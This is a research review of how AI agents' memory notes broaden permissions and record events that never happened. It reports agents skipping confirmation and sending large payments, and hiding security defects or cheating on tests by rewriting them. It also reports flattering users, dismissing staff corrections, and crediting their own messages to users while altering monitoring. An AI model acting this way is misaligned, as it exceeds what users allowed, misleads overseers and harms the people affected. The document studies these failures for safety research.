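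$$\operatorname{sc}(m)\setminus\operatorname{sc}(H)\neq\emptyset$$

In the refund example, sc(*H*) contains one customer's refund, while sc(*m*) contains every refund up to £150.

An agent can also overgeneralise at the read step. Suppose it acts on a memory in a situation *x* outside sc(*H*). If *x* is in sc(*m*), the agent has followed an over-broad note. If *x* is also outside sc(*m*), the agent has applied the note more broadly than it was written. For example, the note might name the customer and the reason for the refund, but in the next session the agent might still conclude that this manager is relaxed about refunds.

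Leaving a condition out of a note can matter a lot. Suppose acting without checking is right in one context, *c*₀, and harmful in every other. A full note records both the action and *c*₀, while a shorter one records only the action.

An agent that follows the wording exactly does no harm with the full note, because it skips the check only in *c*₀. With the shorter note, it skips the check in every context, and its rate of harmful actions becomes *P*(*x* ≠ *c*₀), the chance that the next task comes from a different context. If one task in five comes from *c*₀, that rate is 80%. Both notes record the same action, which was correct when the agent took it.

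A raw transcript helps separate the write step from the read step. It contains the original context, so sc(*m*) equals sc(*H*), and any harm that follows must come from how the agent reads it. But the extra harm from a note, beyond that from a transcript, does not measure the write step alone. A note is short and often reads like an order, which may also lead the agent to apply it even more broadly.

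### Permission to skip confirmation

In the first experiment, each model did 20 small chores for a developer, such as deleting an old to-do file or revoking an unused access token. When it asked for confirmation, the user objected in one of six ways, for instance with "Go ahead, no need to check with me". The model finished the chore and wrote a note. A fresh session then received the note and a higher-stakes task. A model judge rated the stakes at a median of 2 out of 10 for the chores and 9 for the later tasks.

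Liang and colleagues wrote 300 of these later tasks. In 200, the agent could find a reason to ask the user before acting. In the other 100, nobody was available to ask, but an optional check would have revealed the problem. The researchers counted an action as unsafe if the agent took it without asking or checking. The system instruction still told the agent to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted.

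Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet acted unsafely in 66% to 81% of episodes and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the group of tasks. In one task, the user asked the agent to apply the month's payment settings, which would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Without memory, Sonnet never applied them in ten runs. After an earlier chore in which it deleted some benchmark results, Sonnet had written a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". With this note, it applied the payment settings in all ten runs.

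The chores all involved coding, but the effect was about as large in everyday tasks. The same note led Sonnet to cancel a home visit from a carer who was due to give a woman her glaucoma drops. Her son would be there, but he wasn't trained to give them.

The notes also stopped agents from running checks that would not have disturbed anyone. In one task, the agent had to cancel a duplicate appointment and could first compare the two records. Without memory, Sonnet compared them, found that the bookings belonged to different people, and left both in place. With a note that the user preferred decisive action without confirmation prompts, it cancelled one without comparing the records. The user had asked only for fewer interruptions, so skipping the comparison goes beyond even a generous reading of the request.

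A passing remark about speed had a similar effect in another version, where the user said "you should prioritize speed here" and never mentioned confirmation. Depending on the model, 77% to 99% of the resulting notes recorded this as a lasting goal, and only 32 of 575 limited it to the task at hand. With these notes, Sonnet acted unsafely in 51% to 72% of episodes and Opus in 13% to 28%.

Ding and colleagues call it "privilege drift" when an agent silently extends a permission from one purpose to another. They point out that agents without lasting memory avoid this only because their permissions reset between tasks.

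These figures don't show how often such accidents happen in practice, because Liang and colleagues designed every later task to fall outside the scope of the chore and to contain a hidden problem. Some of the objections were also ambiguous. A user who tells an agent "you don't need to keep asking me" may well mean more than one deletion, and a good human assistant might make a note of it, but few people would take it to cover a million-dollar payment.

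### Requests for kindness and for rigour

The second experiment used pairs of opposite requests. In one set of conversations, the user described something painful, such as a failed exam or the loss of a pet, asked for kindness instead of advice, and mentioned a hobby in which criticism would hurt. In the other, the user had suffered because someone had approved faulty work, and was tired of reassurance. Each model wrote ten notes for each kind of conversation. In new sessions, the models then judged work that the user claimed to have written.

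Notes about kindness made the models more lenient. Sonnet 4.6 missed the error in 29% of incorrect mathematical solutions, compared with 22% without memory. When asked to choose between two poems, it chose the user's weaker poem 55% of the time, compared with 21% without memory. The preference for the user's poem rose in all five Claude models, by 26 to 35 percentage points. In one case, the user had failed an exam. Opus 4.7 later reviewed the user's answer to a probability problem, which simplified 66/1326 to 12/221 instead of 11/221. It missed the error in two of ten runs without memory, but missed it with nine of its ten notes about kindness.

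Notes about rigour had the opposite effect, and a larger one. Liang and colleagues wrote 40 sound arguments, and two models confirmed that they contained no fallacies. Without memory, no model claimed to find a flaw in more than 4% of them. With the notes, Opus 4.7 claimed to find one in 60% and Sonnet 5 in 65%. The notes also reduced how often Opus 4.7 chose the user's poem when it was the stronger of the two, from 55% of cases to 24%.

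The contrast between the two kinds of note rules out the possibility that having any text at all in memory produced the effect. If it had, both kinds would have pushed the judgements in the same direction.

However, lost scope doesn't explain all the results for rigour. Some of those users had asked for blunt criticism of their arguments in particular, so a later review of an argument arguably falls within the request. The agents' mistake in those cases was to invent flaws, and they might have done so even if the note had preserved the request's scope. Lost scope explains the kindness results better, since a person who wants comfort on a bad evening hasn't asked for false answers about probability.

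### Repaired tests and hidden defects

Programmers write tests that check whether code does what it should. When a test fails, either the code is wrong or the test is out of date. In the third experiment, the code was correct. An outside supplier had deliberately changed how it behaved, and the agent could not edit it. The right repair was to update the test. Each agent did this in ten sessions and kept its own notes. Opus 4.7 wrote that the read-only file was the "source of truth" and that it should fix the test to match.

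Liang and colleagues then reversed the situation in 50 cases, where the test was right and the code contained a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. The agent should have left the failing test alone and reported the problem. Opus 4.7 hid the defect in 12% of episodes without memory and 77% with its notes. The rate rose from 3% to 82% for Sonnet 5 and from 36% to 96% for GPT-5.6.

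The agents usually hid a defect by rewriting the test's expected result to match the faulty code, the same kind of edit that had been correct before. In the permission case, most of the altered tests passed only if an unknown user could delete things. If someone later repaired the safeguard, those tests would fail and make the repair look like the mistake.

Ten identical repairs give a model unusually one-sided experience, since a real programmer also meets failing tests that have found real faults. But the Sonnet models hid more than half of the defects after a single session. Chance differences in the notes also affected the results. Opus 4.8 hid 41% of defects after ten sessions but only 18% after fifteen. Each figure covers 600 episodes but only six separate sequences of notes, so one or two influential notes could change it a lot.

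The researchers also used ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks in which the tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The instructions prohibited modifying the tests. Notes from the ordinary repairs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. The rate rose 19 points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6, so within each family it rose more for the newer model. For Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, it rose only from 18% to 19%.

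The comparison between models depends on how one counts unfinished runs. Each run could use up to 300 messages, and the researchers counted a run that reached the limit as honest. Among finished runs, cheating rose from 22% to 34% for Fable 5, only from 88% to 95% for Opus 4.7, and from 60% to 95% for Opus 4.8. The rise for Opus 4.8 is large on both measures. Neither way of counting is clearly better. An honest agent facing an impossible test may keep trying until it runs out of messages, and leaving out its run would make agents look less honest than they are.

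### Why reading the notes is not enough

Liang and colleagues compared each permission note with the user's original instruction to measure how much broader the note was. A model judge scored both from 0 (permission for one action on one occasion) to 4 (general permission that includes irreversible actions affecting other people). Of 599 notes by the Claude models, 93% were broader than the instruction. The typical instruction scored 1 and the typical note 3. Two other models also scored the notes and were within one level of the first judge on at least 94% of them.

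But the scores did not consistently predict harm. Notes that scored 2 or less still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for notes that scored 4. In a note about deleting a file, Opus 4.7 once wrote that a quick safety check before acting was "still fine". A later session with this note removed a step from a company's storage setup as its first action, without doing the check. Every reader on the account could then open confidential files.

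The differences between models support the same conclusion. Every Claude model, including Fable 5, broadened its notes by at least 1.6 levels on average. Yet Fable 5 acted unsafely in only about 5% of episodes with its notes, so it must have been more careful when it read them. GPT-5.6 wrote much narrower notes. Only 15% of its permission notes stated a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models. GPT-5.6's notes still made it act unsafely more often.

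The wording does have some influence. When the researchers filled Sonnet 4.6's memory file with details of the user's hobbies before the chore, fewer of its notes contained a standing rule, and its rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%. The notes that did contain a rule were as harmful as before.

A sweeping rule in an agent's notes is a warning sign, but a narrowly worded rule may still be unsafe. A filter for malicious text wouldn't catch either kind, because the notes contain nothing malicious and often no false statement about the past. To check a note, a reviewer would have to run the agent with and without it, on tasks that resemble the original episode and on tasks that don't.

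### When the full transcript does as much harm

In most tests, agents did less harm after reading a transcript than after reading their own note. The table gives results for the 200 tasks in which the agent could have asked the user and for the 50 broken safeguards.

| Model | Unsafe actions, no memory | With transcript | With note | Defects hidden, no memory | With transcript | With note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
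| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Four of the five models did not hide defects more often when given the transcripts of the repairs. These agents could apparently see from the original episode that the new case was different. This is the study's clearest evidence that writing the note caused the harm.

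The evidence on permissions is less clear-cut. Opus 4.8 acted unsafely as often with a transcript as with a note, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in a third of episodes after reading a complete record of a trivial deletion. The transcripts were most harmful in 47 tasks where the agent had to carry out a batch of supposedly reviewed decisions, one of which was wrong. In one batch of disability assessments, the wrong decision concerned a blind man who had received a request for evidence in a format he couldn't read. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in about 83% of these tasks with either kind of memory, and both Opus models did slightly worse with transcripts than with notes.

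Liang and colleagues don't know why batches are different. The assurance that someone had reviewed the decisions and the remembered request not to ask questions might give the agent two reasons to think another check is unnecessary. Whatever the cause, better notes would not have prevented these failures, because nothing was missing from the transcripts.

Agents can also apply a fairly specific note to cases it doesn't cover. After the test repairs, Opus 4.8 had recorded a pattern involving updates from one named supplier. On an ImpossibleBench task about Django, a tool for building websites, it first recognised that the note didn't apply, remarking that the task was "not the small repo pattern in my memory notes". After its honest solution failed, it decided that the task matched the pattern "exactly" and edited the test.

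Other studies suggest that notes generally influence agents more than the conversations they came from. *Recalling Too Well* compared three commercial-style memory systems with plain chat history and found that the memory systems produced two to four times as much sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user, on scientific questions. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes how sycophancy can occur even when a memory is accurate. In one case involving a finance report summary, the agent's memory recorded that the user generally preferred something called Model Atlas because it was familiar and quick to set up. The agent treated this preference as the user's goal, when it was only background. In other cases, agents applied one person's preference to a decision that several people shared.

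All the later tasks in *The Memory Trap* lie outside the scope of the memory, so the study can't show what an agent would lose by generalising less. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested agents both where a remembered preference applied and where it didn't. The agents worked for four simulated users, based on characters from television comedies, over 99 sessions covering four months. Each user had preferences about matters such as when to ask for confirmation, and about a third of these differed between work and private life. Users revealed their preferences only through their reactions to what the agent did. Agents that kept notes in files chose the right behaviour more often than agents without memory, but they also carried preferences from one part of a user's life into the other. Three systems that retrieved past material did no better than agents without memory.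 Because the design that learned most about its users also overgeneralised, it would be hard to solve the problem just by having agents remember less.

### Broad claims in summaries of research

Language models also broaden claims when they have no user to please and no task to finish. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for three changes:

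- A statement about a particular group becomes one about a whole category, such as "statins reduce the risk of heart attacks".
- A result in the past tense moves into the present tense.
- A description of a result becomes a recommendation.

One trial found that specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary, Llama 3.3 70B described dulaglutide as an effective and safe treatment option for such patients and omitted the doses and the duration.

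Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3, broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. Medical experts' summaries did not differ reliably from the original articles in how broad their conclusions were, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a simple request for a summary.

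Most of the errors made conclusions broader. With the simple request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of 100 medical abstracts and narrowed three. Part of this imbalance comes from the sample, in which 80 abstracts had restricted conclusions that a model could broaden and only 20 had general ones that it could narrow. ChatGPT-4o broadened 60% of the restricted conclusions and narrowed 15% of the general ones. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 18% and 15%, so its errors look more like noise.

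Claude's good result is surprising because in *The Memory Trap*, Claude models wrote broad notes and GPT-5.6 wrote narrow ones. The models are from different generations, but the task probably matters too, since a model that summarises a clinical trial faithfully can still turn a remark about one file into a rule about every file.

Newer research agents have the same problem. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined reports that seven systems had written from many sources. For each main conclusion, one model searched the cited documents for support, another searched them for limits and contrary evidence, and a third scored how far the conclusion went beyond what they had found. By this measure, 25% to 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions were materially overstated, compared with 45% to 54% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 85% to 93% of Gemini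 Deep Research's. One recurring fault was reporting a result from a particular set-up without its conditions. The rates may be too high, because a person who checked some of the conclusions agreed with only 62% of the model's verdicts of material overstatement. The measure also detects only overstatement, so it can't show whether the agents are sometimes too cautious.

Many of the agents had not read what they cited. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of its cited documents and relied mainly on search results. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave it the full documents and told it to calibrate its claims, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 61% to 25%. The documents alone reduced it only to 51%, and the instruction alone to 44%. An agent writing a note at the end of a session already has the evidence in its context, so a well-chosen instruction might help there too. The wording seems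 to matter, since a general request for accuracy failed in the earlier study.

### Why notes become broader

Part of the explanation is that leaving out a condition can only widen a permission. The refund was for one customer, on one day, with the manager's agreement, because of a move abroad. If an agent has an 80% chance of keeping each of these four conditions in its note, independently of the others, it will keep all four in 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of notes. The other 59% will be too broad, and none will be too narrow. An agent that forgot details at random would therefore tend to write overly broad rules even if it had no preference for them.

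The instruction to write a note can also encourage overly broad rules. Liang and colleagues asked their agents to keep a note about the user "to help them in future sessions", and a note about one deleted file would be little help. Some developers ask for breadth outright. In the memory prompt from *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), the model should store a rule only if it remains useful without the names, values and wording of the original case. This is a sensible way to get lessons that transfer, but an agent could easily remove a limit on when the rule applies along with the names. But the request for useful notes can't be the whole cause, because GPT-5.6 received much the same request and seldom wrote a standing rule.

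Developers ask for general lessons because overly specific ones are of little use. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, had agents learn only from failed tasks and checked the resulting lessons by hand. Between 20% and 35% of the updates had lost a condition or become more certain than the evidence allowed. One update turned advice to go back before starting a new search into advice to always go back from a results page. But in four of five set-ups, agents given only the verified lessons still did no better on new tasks than agents given none. The correct lessons were too closely tied to the tasks they came from. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) also lists both over-specialised and over-general memories.

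Training may also lead models to make sweeping statements. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones, and that models learned to overgeneralize from scientists, who often overstate their results. They tested neither idea. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues later asked people and models how best to report a typical finding (*Generics in science communication*, 2026). Only 6% of people chose the unqualified statement "XYZ is an effective treatment", while ChatGPT-5 chose it 52% of the time. DeepSeek, like most people, usually preferred "This study suggests".

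Both models also interpreted such statements more broadly than people did. On a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people", ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher than members of the public without advanced degrees did, and DeepSeek rated them 0.53 points higher. Psychologists and medical researchers rated them lower than the public did. A model with this tendency could broaden a rule twice, once when it writes a plain statement in its notes and again when a later session reads that statement as universal. This might explain why fairly narrow notes still did so much harm, although rating sentences about medicine is very different from deciding whether to make a payment.

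A reader of a short text is also less likely to notice what it leaves out. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion, where authors tend to put their doubts. A later session that has only the note may likewise miss any caveats the note left out.

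### Which values the broadening moves

Broadening biases rules towards wider scope, but the content of the episode determines which value shifts. A request for kindness made Opus 4.7 too generous, and a request for rigour made the same model too harsh.

The effect on an agent's values over many episodes therefore depends on the mixture of episodes. Suppose a share *q* of its notes push towards leniency and the rest towards strictness, and that each note reaches an extra share *b* of later situations because of its breadth. If the agent follows both kinds equally, the net push is

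$$bq - b(1-q) = b(2q-1)$$

If equal numbers of notes favour and oppose leniency, their pushes cancel. If nine notes in ten favour leniency, the net push is 0.8*b*, which grows with the breadth of the notes. So an agent that broadens all its notes will exaggerate any imbalance in its experience.

An agent's rules about permissions probably lean towards acting without asking, because most of its work is routine and users will complain about unnecessary questions far more often than about a question it failed to ask.

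This is a guess about how people use agents, and the experiments don't settle it. Liang and colleagues tested opposite requests only for feedback. They didn't include a user who wanted more confirmation, or a series of failing tests that had each found a real fault. Testing a chore in which the user thanks the agent for asking would show whether agents generalize caution as readily as permission. They also didn't test an agent whose notes contained both kinds of request. Two conflicting notes might cancel each other out, or they might more usefully lead the agent to ask what was different about the two occasions.

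## Records of things that did not happen

A confabulated memory records something that never happened, whereas an over-broad rule at least starts from a real episode. The furniture-shop agent, for example, noted that the warehouse had confirmed the loss of a wardrobe, when it had not.

Language models often state falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. An ordinary hallucination is an error in one output, but a confabulated memory does more damage because later sessions rely on it and may write further notes that support it. For example, once the furniture-shop agent has ordered a replacement wardrobe, the order looks like evidence that the first one was lost.

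A later session is unlikely to catch the mistake. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) examined agents that carry a compressed memory from one step of a task to the next. The compression removes the source of each conclusion, so the agent can't check it again. In all five models, a single wrong memory passed through every later step, and the agents stated it confidently. *KEEPER* (2026) calls the survival of such claims through successive rewrites "self-consistency bias".

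### The mug and the tomato

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) searched for confabulated memories in existing logs from Reflexion, an early system in which an agent writes a reflection after each failure. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 and had up to 15 attempts at each household task in a text-based simulator. The simulator restated the task at the start of every attempt, so the agent always had the correct description, regardless of what its memory contained.

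Let *τ* be a task, obj(*τ*) its target object, such as a mug, and *r*<sub>t</sub> the reflection that the agent writes after attempt *t*. Dixit and colleagues count the reflection as confabulated if it doesn't mention the object:

$$\operatorname{obj}(\tau)\notin r_t$$

This measure is easy to compute but imprecise. It would classify a reflection that only advises searching the cabinets more carefully as confabulated, although that reflection invents nothing, and it would miss one that names the mug but invents its location.

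They also measure how often an agent repeats itself. For a memory with reflections *r*₀ to *r*ₙ, the Reflection Repetition Rate is

$$\text{RRR}=\frac{\text{number of reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one}}{n}$$

where a near-copy has a text similarity of at least 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent writes five reflections. The second is new, the third and fourth repeat it almost word for word, and the fifth is new again. Two of the four reflections after the first are near-copies, so the rate is 2/4 = 0.5. Dixit and colleagues call a memory "frozen" at 0.5 or above. The rate measures repetition and not truth, since an agent that keeps repeating good advice scores high and one that invents something new every time scores zero.

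Of the 50 tasks on which the agent wrote at least one reflection, 16 had frozen memories. The agent needed an average of 7.6 attempts on these tasks and 1.5 on the others. None of the 121 reflections on the 16 tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

However, the paper is inconsistent about how well the agent did with these memories. According to the text, it solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, but a table lists solution times below ten for 12 of them. If the table is right, it is puzzling that the reflections never mention the correct object, because an agent looking for the wrong object should not complete the task. The agent may have ignored its reflections and followed the restated instructions, or the comparison may be wrong. Dixit and colleagues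 took each target object from the name of a game file, and if they paired some files with the wrong logs, accurate reflections would look confabulated. Checking each reflection against the task text in the same log would show whether this happened.

To test whether the memories caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 tasks again and wiped the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt. With memory, those two had taken seven and eight attempts. It failed to solve the other 14 within ten attempts, and they conclude that these were too hard for the model. But their table shows that the agent had solved ten of those 14 in fewer than ten attempts with memory, so the memory may have helped on those tasks, or the new runs may have differed from the old ones in some other way.

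A slightly newer model, GPT-4o mini, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections. It still solved only two of the 16 tasks, and its reflections had a repetition rate of 0.53, not far below GPT-3.5's 0.64. It also made a new kind of mistake in one task, where it copied the numbered plans from its reflections into its commands for nine attempts in a row, and the simulator replied "Nothing happens" each time.

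In Dixit and colleagues' remedy, a program does part of the diagnosis instead of the model. It reads the log and lists the actions that had no effect or that the agent repeated in a loop. The model is then told to explain these failures without inventing its own interpretation and to write a new plan. With this method, 86% of GPT-3.5's reflections named the right object and the repetition rate fell to 0.10. But the agent solved only three of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory. The list of failures may also have contributed little to the increase in correct mentions, because the new instruction restates the task and asks for exact object names. On four programming problems, the agent using this method solved one that it had previously failed and failed one that it had previously solved.

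### A meeting with security

A stranger case comes from *Project Vend*, Anthropic's June 2025 account of an agent that ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent was a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that could search the web, write to customers and suppliers, set prices and keep notes. Employees of Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shelves.

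On 31 March, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon address of the Simpsons. The next morning, it said that it would deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic's employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and the agent tried to send several emails to the company's security team.

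The agent eventually noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes then recorded a meeting that never took place, in which security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a real person as an April Fool's joke. It gave this explanation to employees, stopped claiming to be human and went back to running the shop.

The agent's behaviour improved around the time it wrote this false record, which gave it a way to reconcile its earlier claims with what people were telling it. It is unclear whether the record helped the agent recover, because Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or how it ended.

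The record could still mislead later sessions. Because the note described the episode as a prank, a session that read it would not learn that the agent had invented a colleague and a signed contract. That session would have no reason to check for similar mistakes and some reason to distrust the staff. Anthropic doesn't report either effect.

### When a false record overrules a correction

Agents in the AI Village have recorded false versions of disagreements with the people who run it. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes how several agents spent a day searching for a document that one or more of them had hallucinated. The agents took it as gaslighting when people told them the document did not exist. Their logs contained long discussions of it, but these were evidence only that they had looked for it. A Claude Opus 4.5 agent later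 wrote in a history of the Village that the agents had chosen "to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

AI Digest's *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* appears to give the organisers' account of the same search. It traces the invented files to OpenAI's o3 model. The agents were looking for a data sheet for one of their projects, and had earlier looked for a list of 93 contacts to invite to an event.

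In the history, a mistake about a file became a lesson about whom to trust. A session that accepted the lesson might resist a correct instruction from the staff, so this is the clearest example of a confabulated memory that could change an agent's values. But Kozobarich doesn't report that any agent later read the history and acted on it, and says the agents usually accept human corrections.

Another correction was lost during a game in which some agents were secretly saboteurs. The agents voted out Claude Code after it had a technical failure. The next day, an administrator explained that the failure was real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one of them then recorded in its memory that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

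A false record can also become more exaggerated as agents act on it. The Village agents built a web tool for checking whether people qualified for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automatic rejection. The agents treated the reply as proof that their tool was useful and wrote in memory that all future outreach should mention it. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that the charity's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

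### Mistaking its own words for the user's

False memories of what a user said matter especially for values, because an agent takes its permissions from the user. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, a blogger describes asking the coding agent for the five worst errors in a draft article. The agent listed them, then wrote itself a message saying that the errors were all intentional and that it should publish the draft, which it did. When challenged, it replied that the blogger had written the message. The AI researcher Edward James Young has seen Claude Code, while it was monitoring training runs, write itself messages labelled "Human:" and then change its monitoring as they instructed.

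Both cases happened within a session, and there is no report in either account that the invented instruction was saved to a lasting note. But an agent that has attributed its own words to the user could easily record them as the user's.

"Reality monitoring" is psychologists' term for the ability to tell what one has imagined from what one has perceived. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard tested this ability in six versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models (*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, 2026). In some trials, the model received a pair of words and had to copy the second. In others, it received one word and had to supply the second itself. After 10 or 20 trials in one conversation, the researchers asked the model where each second word had come from.

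Without feedback on their answers, the models correctly identified 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own, crediting the user with the other 62%. This was mostly a general tendency to answer "the user", since most of the models could barely tell the two sources apart, although Llama 3.3 70B was much better at it. When the question came straight after each word, all six models identified every one of their own words. When Ranjan and colleagues told the models after each answer whether it was right, the difference in accuracy between the two sources disappeared.

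Systems that extract memories from conversations can also store false details that an assistant mentions and the user never confirms. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, tested this by having a simulated assistant mention such details. In one example, a user's friends are Linda and Joseph, but the assistant says it remembers Linda and Mark, and the system stores Mark. In the shorter of two sets of conversations, five memory systems stored between 19% and 55% of these false details. The system that stored the fewest also captured only 15% of the true information it should have kept.

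These results suggest that an agent could record a permission the user never gave. For example, the agent proposes skipping a check, the user replies about something else, and the agent writes in its notes that the user agreed. Neither Ranjan and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested this. Mistakes about word pairs and friends' names matter much less, and the models in the first study are small by current standards.

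### Where the inventions come from

Confabulated memories would push an agent's values in a consistent direction only if their content followed a pattern, and the best evidence suggests that it follows what the model expects. Google's technical report on *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the model playing an early Pokémon game in which a thirsty guard blocks the way. In later remakes, the player has to bring him tea, but the original game has no tea. Gemini spent many hours looking for it, probably because it had learned about the remakes in training and applied this knowledge to the wrong version. The report calls the wider problem "context poisoning", in which false information enters the agent's goals and summaries and can take a very long time to remove. The missing files in the AI Village fit the same explanation, because an event would normally have a contact list and a data project would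 have a data sheet.

There is less evidence that inventions come from earlier episodes. In one household task, examining a mug under a lamp, Dixit and colleagues found that the agent followed a search plan from a previous room layout for its first three attempts. This was the third task their remedy solved.

An agent may also invent something to make its account coherent. The meeting with security fits this explanation well, and Kozobarich reports that Village agents sometimes fill a gap in their memory with a plausible explanation and then treat it as fact. But these are interpretations of individual cases. A test would compare agents that have a gap in their records and a contradiction to explain with agents that have the same gap but no contradiction.

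A user's messages can also prompt a model to invent experiences. Chen (2026) found in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* that a model invented a personal past, such as pets or a working-class childhood, in about 40% of its replies to messages that encouraged it to share something about itself. A single instruction stopped this. Chen studied live conversations rather than notes, but an invented childhood saved in notes would give later sessions a false basis for closeness with the user.

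### Whether invented memories move values

In the best evidence from a recent model, Cloos and colleagues found that their thirteen copies of Claude Opus 4.7 recorded different false beliefs about the simulated island, and some recorded none. One agent decided that a ring flew farther than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulation had no aerodynamics. If the copies' inventions followed expectations from their shared training, many copies should have made similar mistakes.

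Some agents corrected their own records. One had recorded as fact that it could not place a rock, but later tried at a greater height and succeeded. Another had recorded a "50-cycle juggling marathon", then realised that the cycles had been too short for real catches, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. These agents had time to experiment and got clear feedback on their actions. An agent that misremembers a user's permission may get no such feedback. The island was also unfamiliar, so the model had fewer expectations about it than it would have about an office or a shop.

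*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "false memory", a term in its title, to mean a memory that an agent applies where it no longer holds. In one test, every positive film review in memory carried the tag "[!]", and the model could wrongly learn that the tag meant praise. Tran and colleagues' method uses the model's internal state before it answers to estimate whether the memory will mislead it. Given one misleading case and one sound one, the method ranked them correctly 76% to 97% of the time, depending on the kind of error. But the tests used a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters, and none involved an event that the agent had invented, so the results don't show how often current models confabulate.

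No study seems to have shown that confabulated memories move an agent's values in a consistent direction. Invented approvals are the most likely to do so, because some models readily attribute their own words to the user. An agent usually proposes things it is inclined to do, so a note that attributes its proposals to the user would tend to record approval for those inclinations. The hot stove effect might counteract this by making invented refusals last longer than invented approvals.

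An experiment could measure how often agents invent approvals and how often they invent refusals. An agent would propose an action, and the user would reply about something else without agreeing or refusing. Researchers would then count how many of the agent's notes recorded an approval and how many a refusal, and give those notes to new sessions facing the same decision. Some of the proposed actions should be cautious, such as making a backup first, to show whether the agent invents approval for whatever it proposes or mainly for taking risks.

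## What is lost when a memory is rewritten many times

The distortions described so far can all arise the first time an agent writes something down. Consolidation adds another. An agent that runs for months has to keep shortening its notes, and it usually makes each new summary from the previous one instead of from the log.

### Three rewrites of one note

Suppose the furniture-shop agent hears something useful about deliveries and writes: "Priya in the warehouse thinks drivers can leave a sofa without a signature if the customer has agreed in writing. She is going to check."

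That evening, the agent shortens this to "Priya: drivers can probably leave sofas without a signature if the customer agrees in writing." At the end of the week, it merges its delivery notes and rewrites the entry as "Drivers can leave sofas without a signature if the customer agrees." A month later, the entry reads only "Sofas don't need a signature."

The first rewrite dropped the promised check. The second dropped Priya's name, the remaining doubt and the need for the agreement to be in writing, and the third dropped the agreement itself. An agent that reads the last version has no reason to ask the customer, and it can't tell that Priya made the claim or that she was unsure of it. *Slipstream* (2026) describes real failures involving the same kind of information. In one, the critical detail was that the agent had only partly verified a candidate answer. In another, it was that the agent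 was supposed to leave a particular file alone.

Many agents run the same loop within a single session. When the context window is nearly full, the software has the model summarise its work and replaces the history with the summary. Developers call this context compaction. As in Du's equation for the write step, the new memory depends only on the old memory and the latest experience, not on the full log. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each compaction works on the output of an earlier one and can only discard more. If each rewrite has a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail has a 35% chance of surviving ten rewrites. If the agent rewrote its memory from the full log each time, the tenth version would have a 90% chance of including the detail.

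### Memory that helps and then stops helping

The fullest study of this loop is *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, in which agents distilled lessons from a long series of tasks and kept updating those lessons. Performance typically rose at first and then declined. In a simulated online shop, agents using Agent Workflow Memory succeeded 64% of the time with notes from eight examples but 20% with notes from 128, no better than with no memory.

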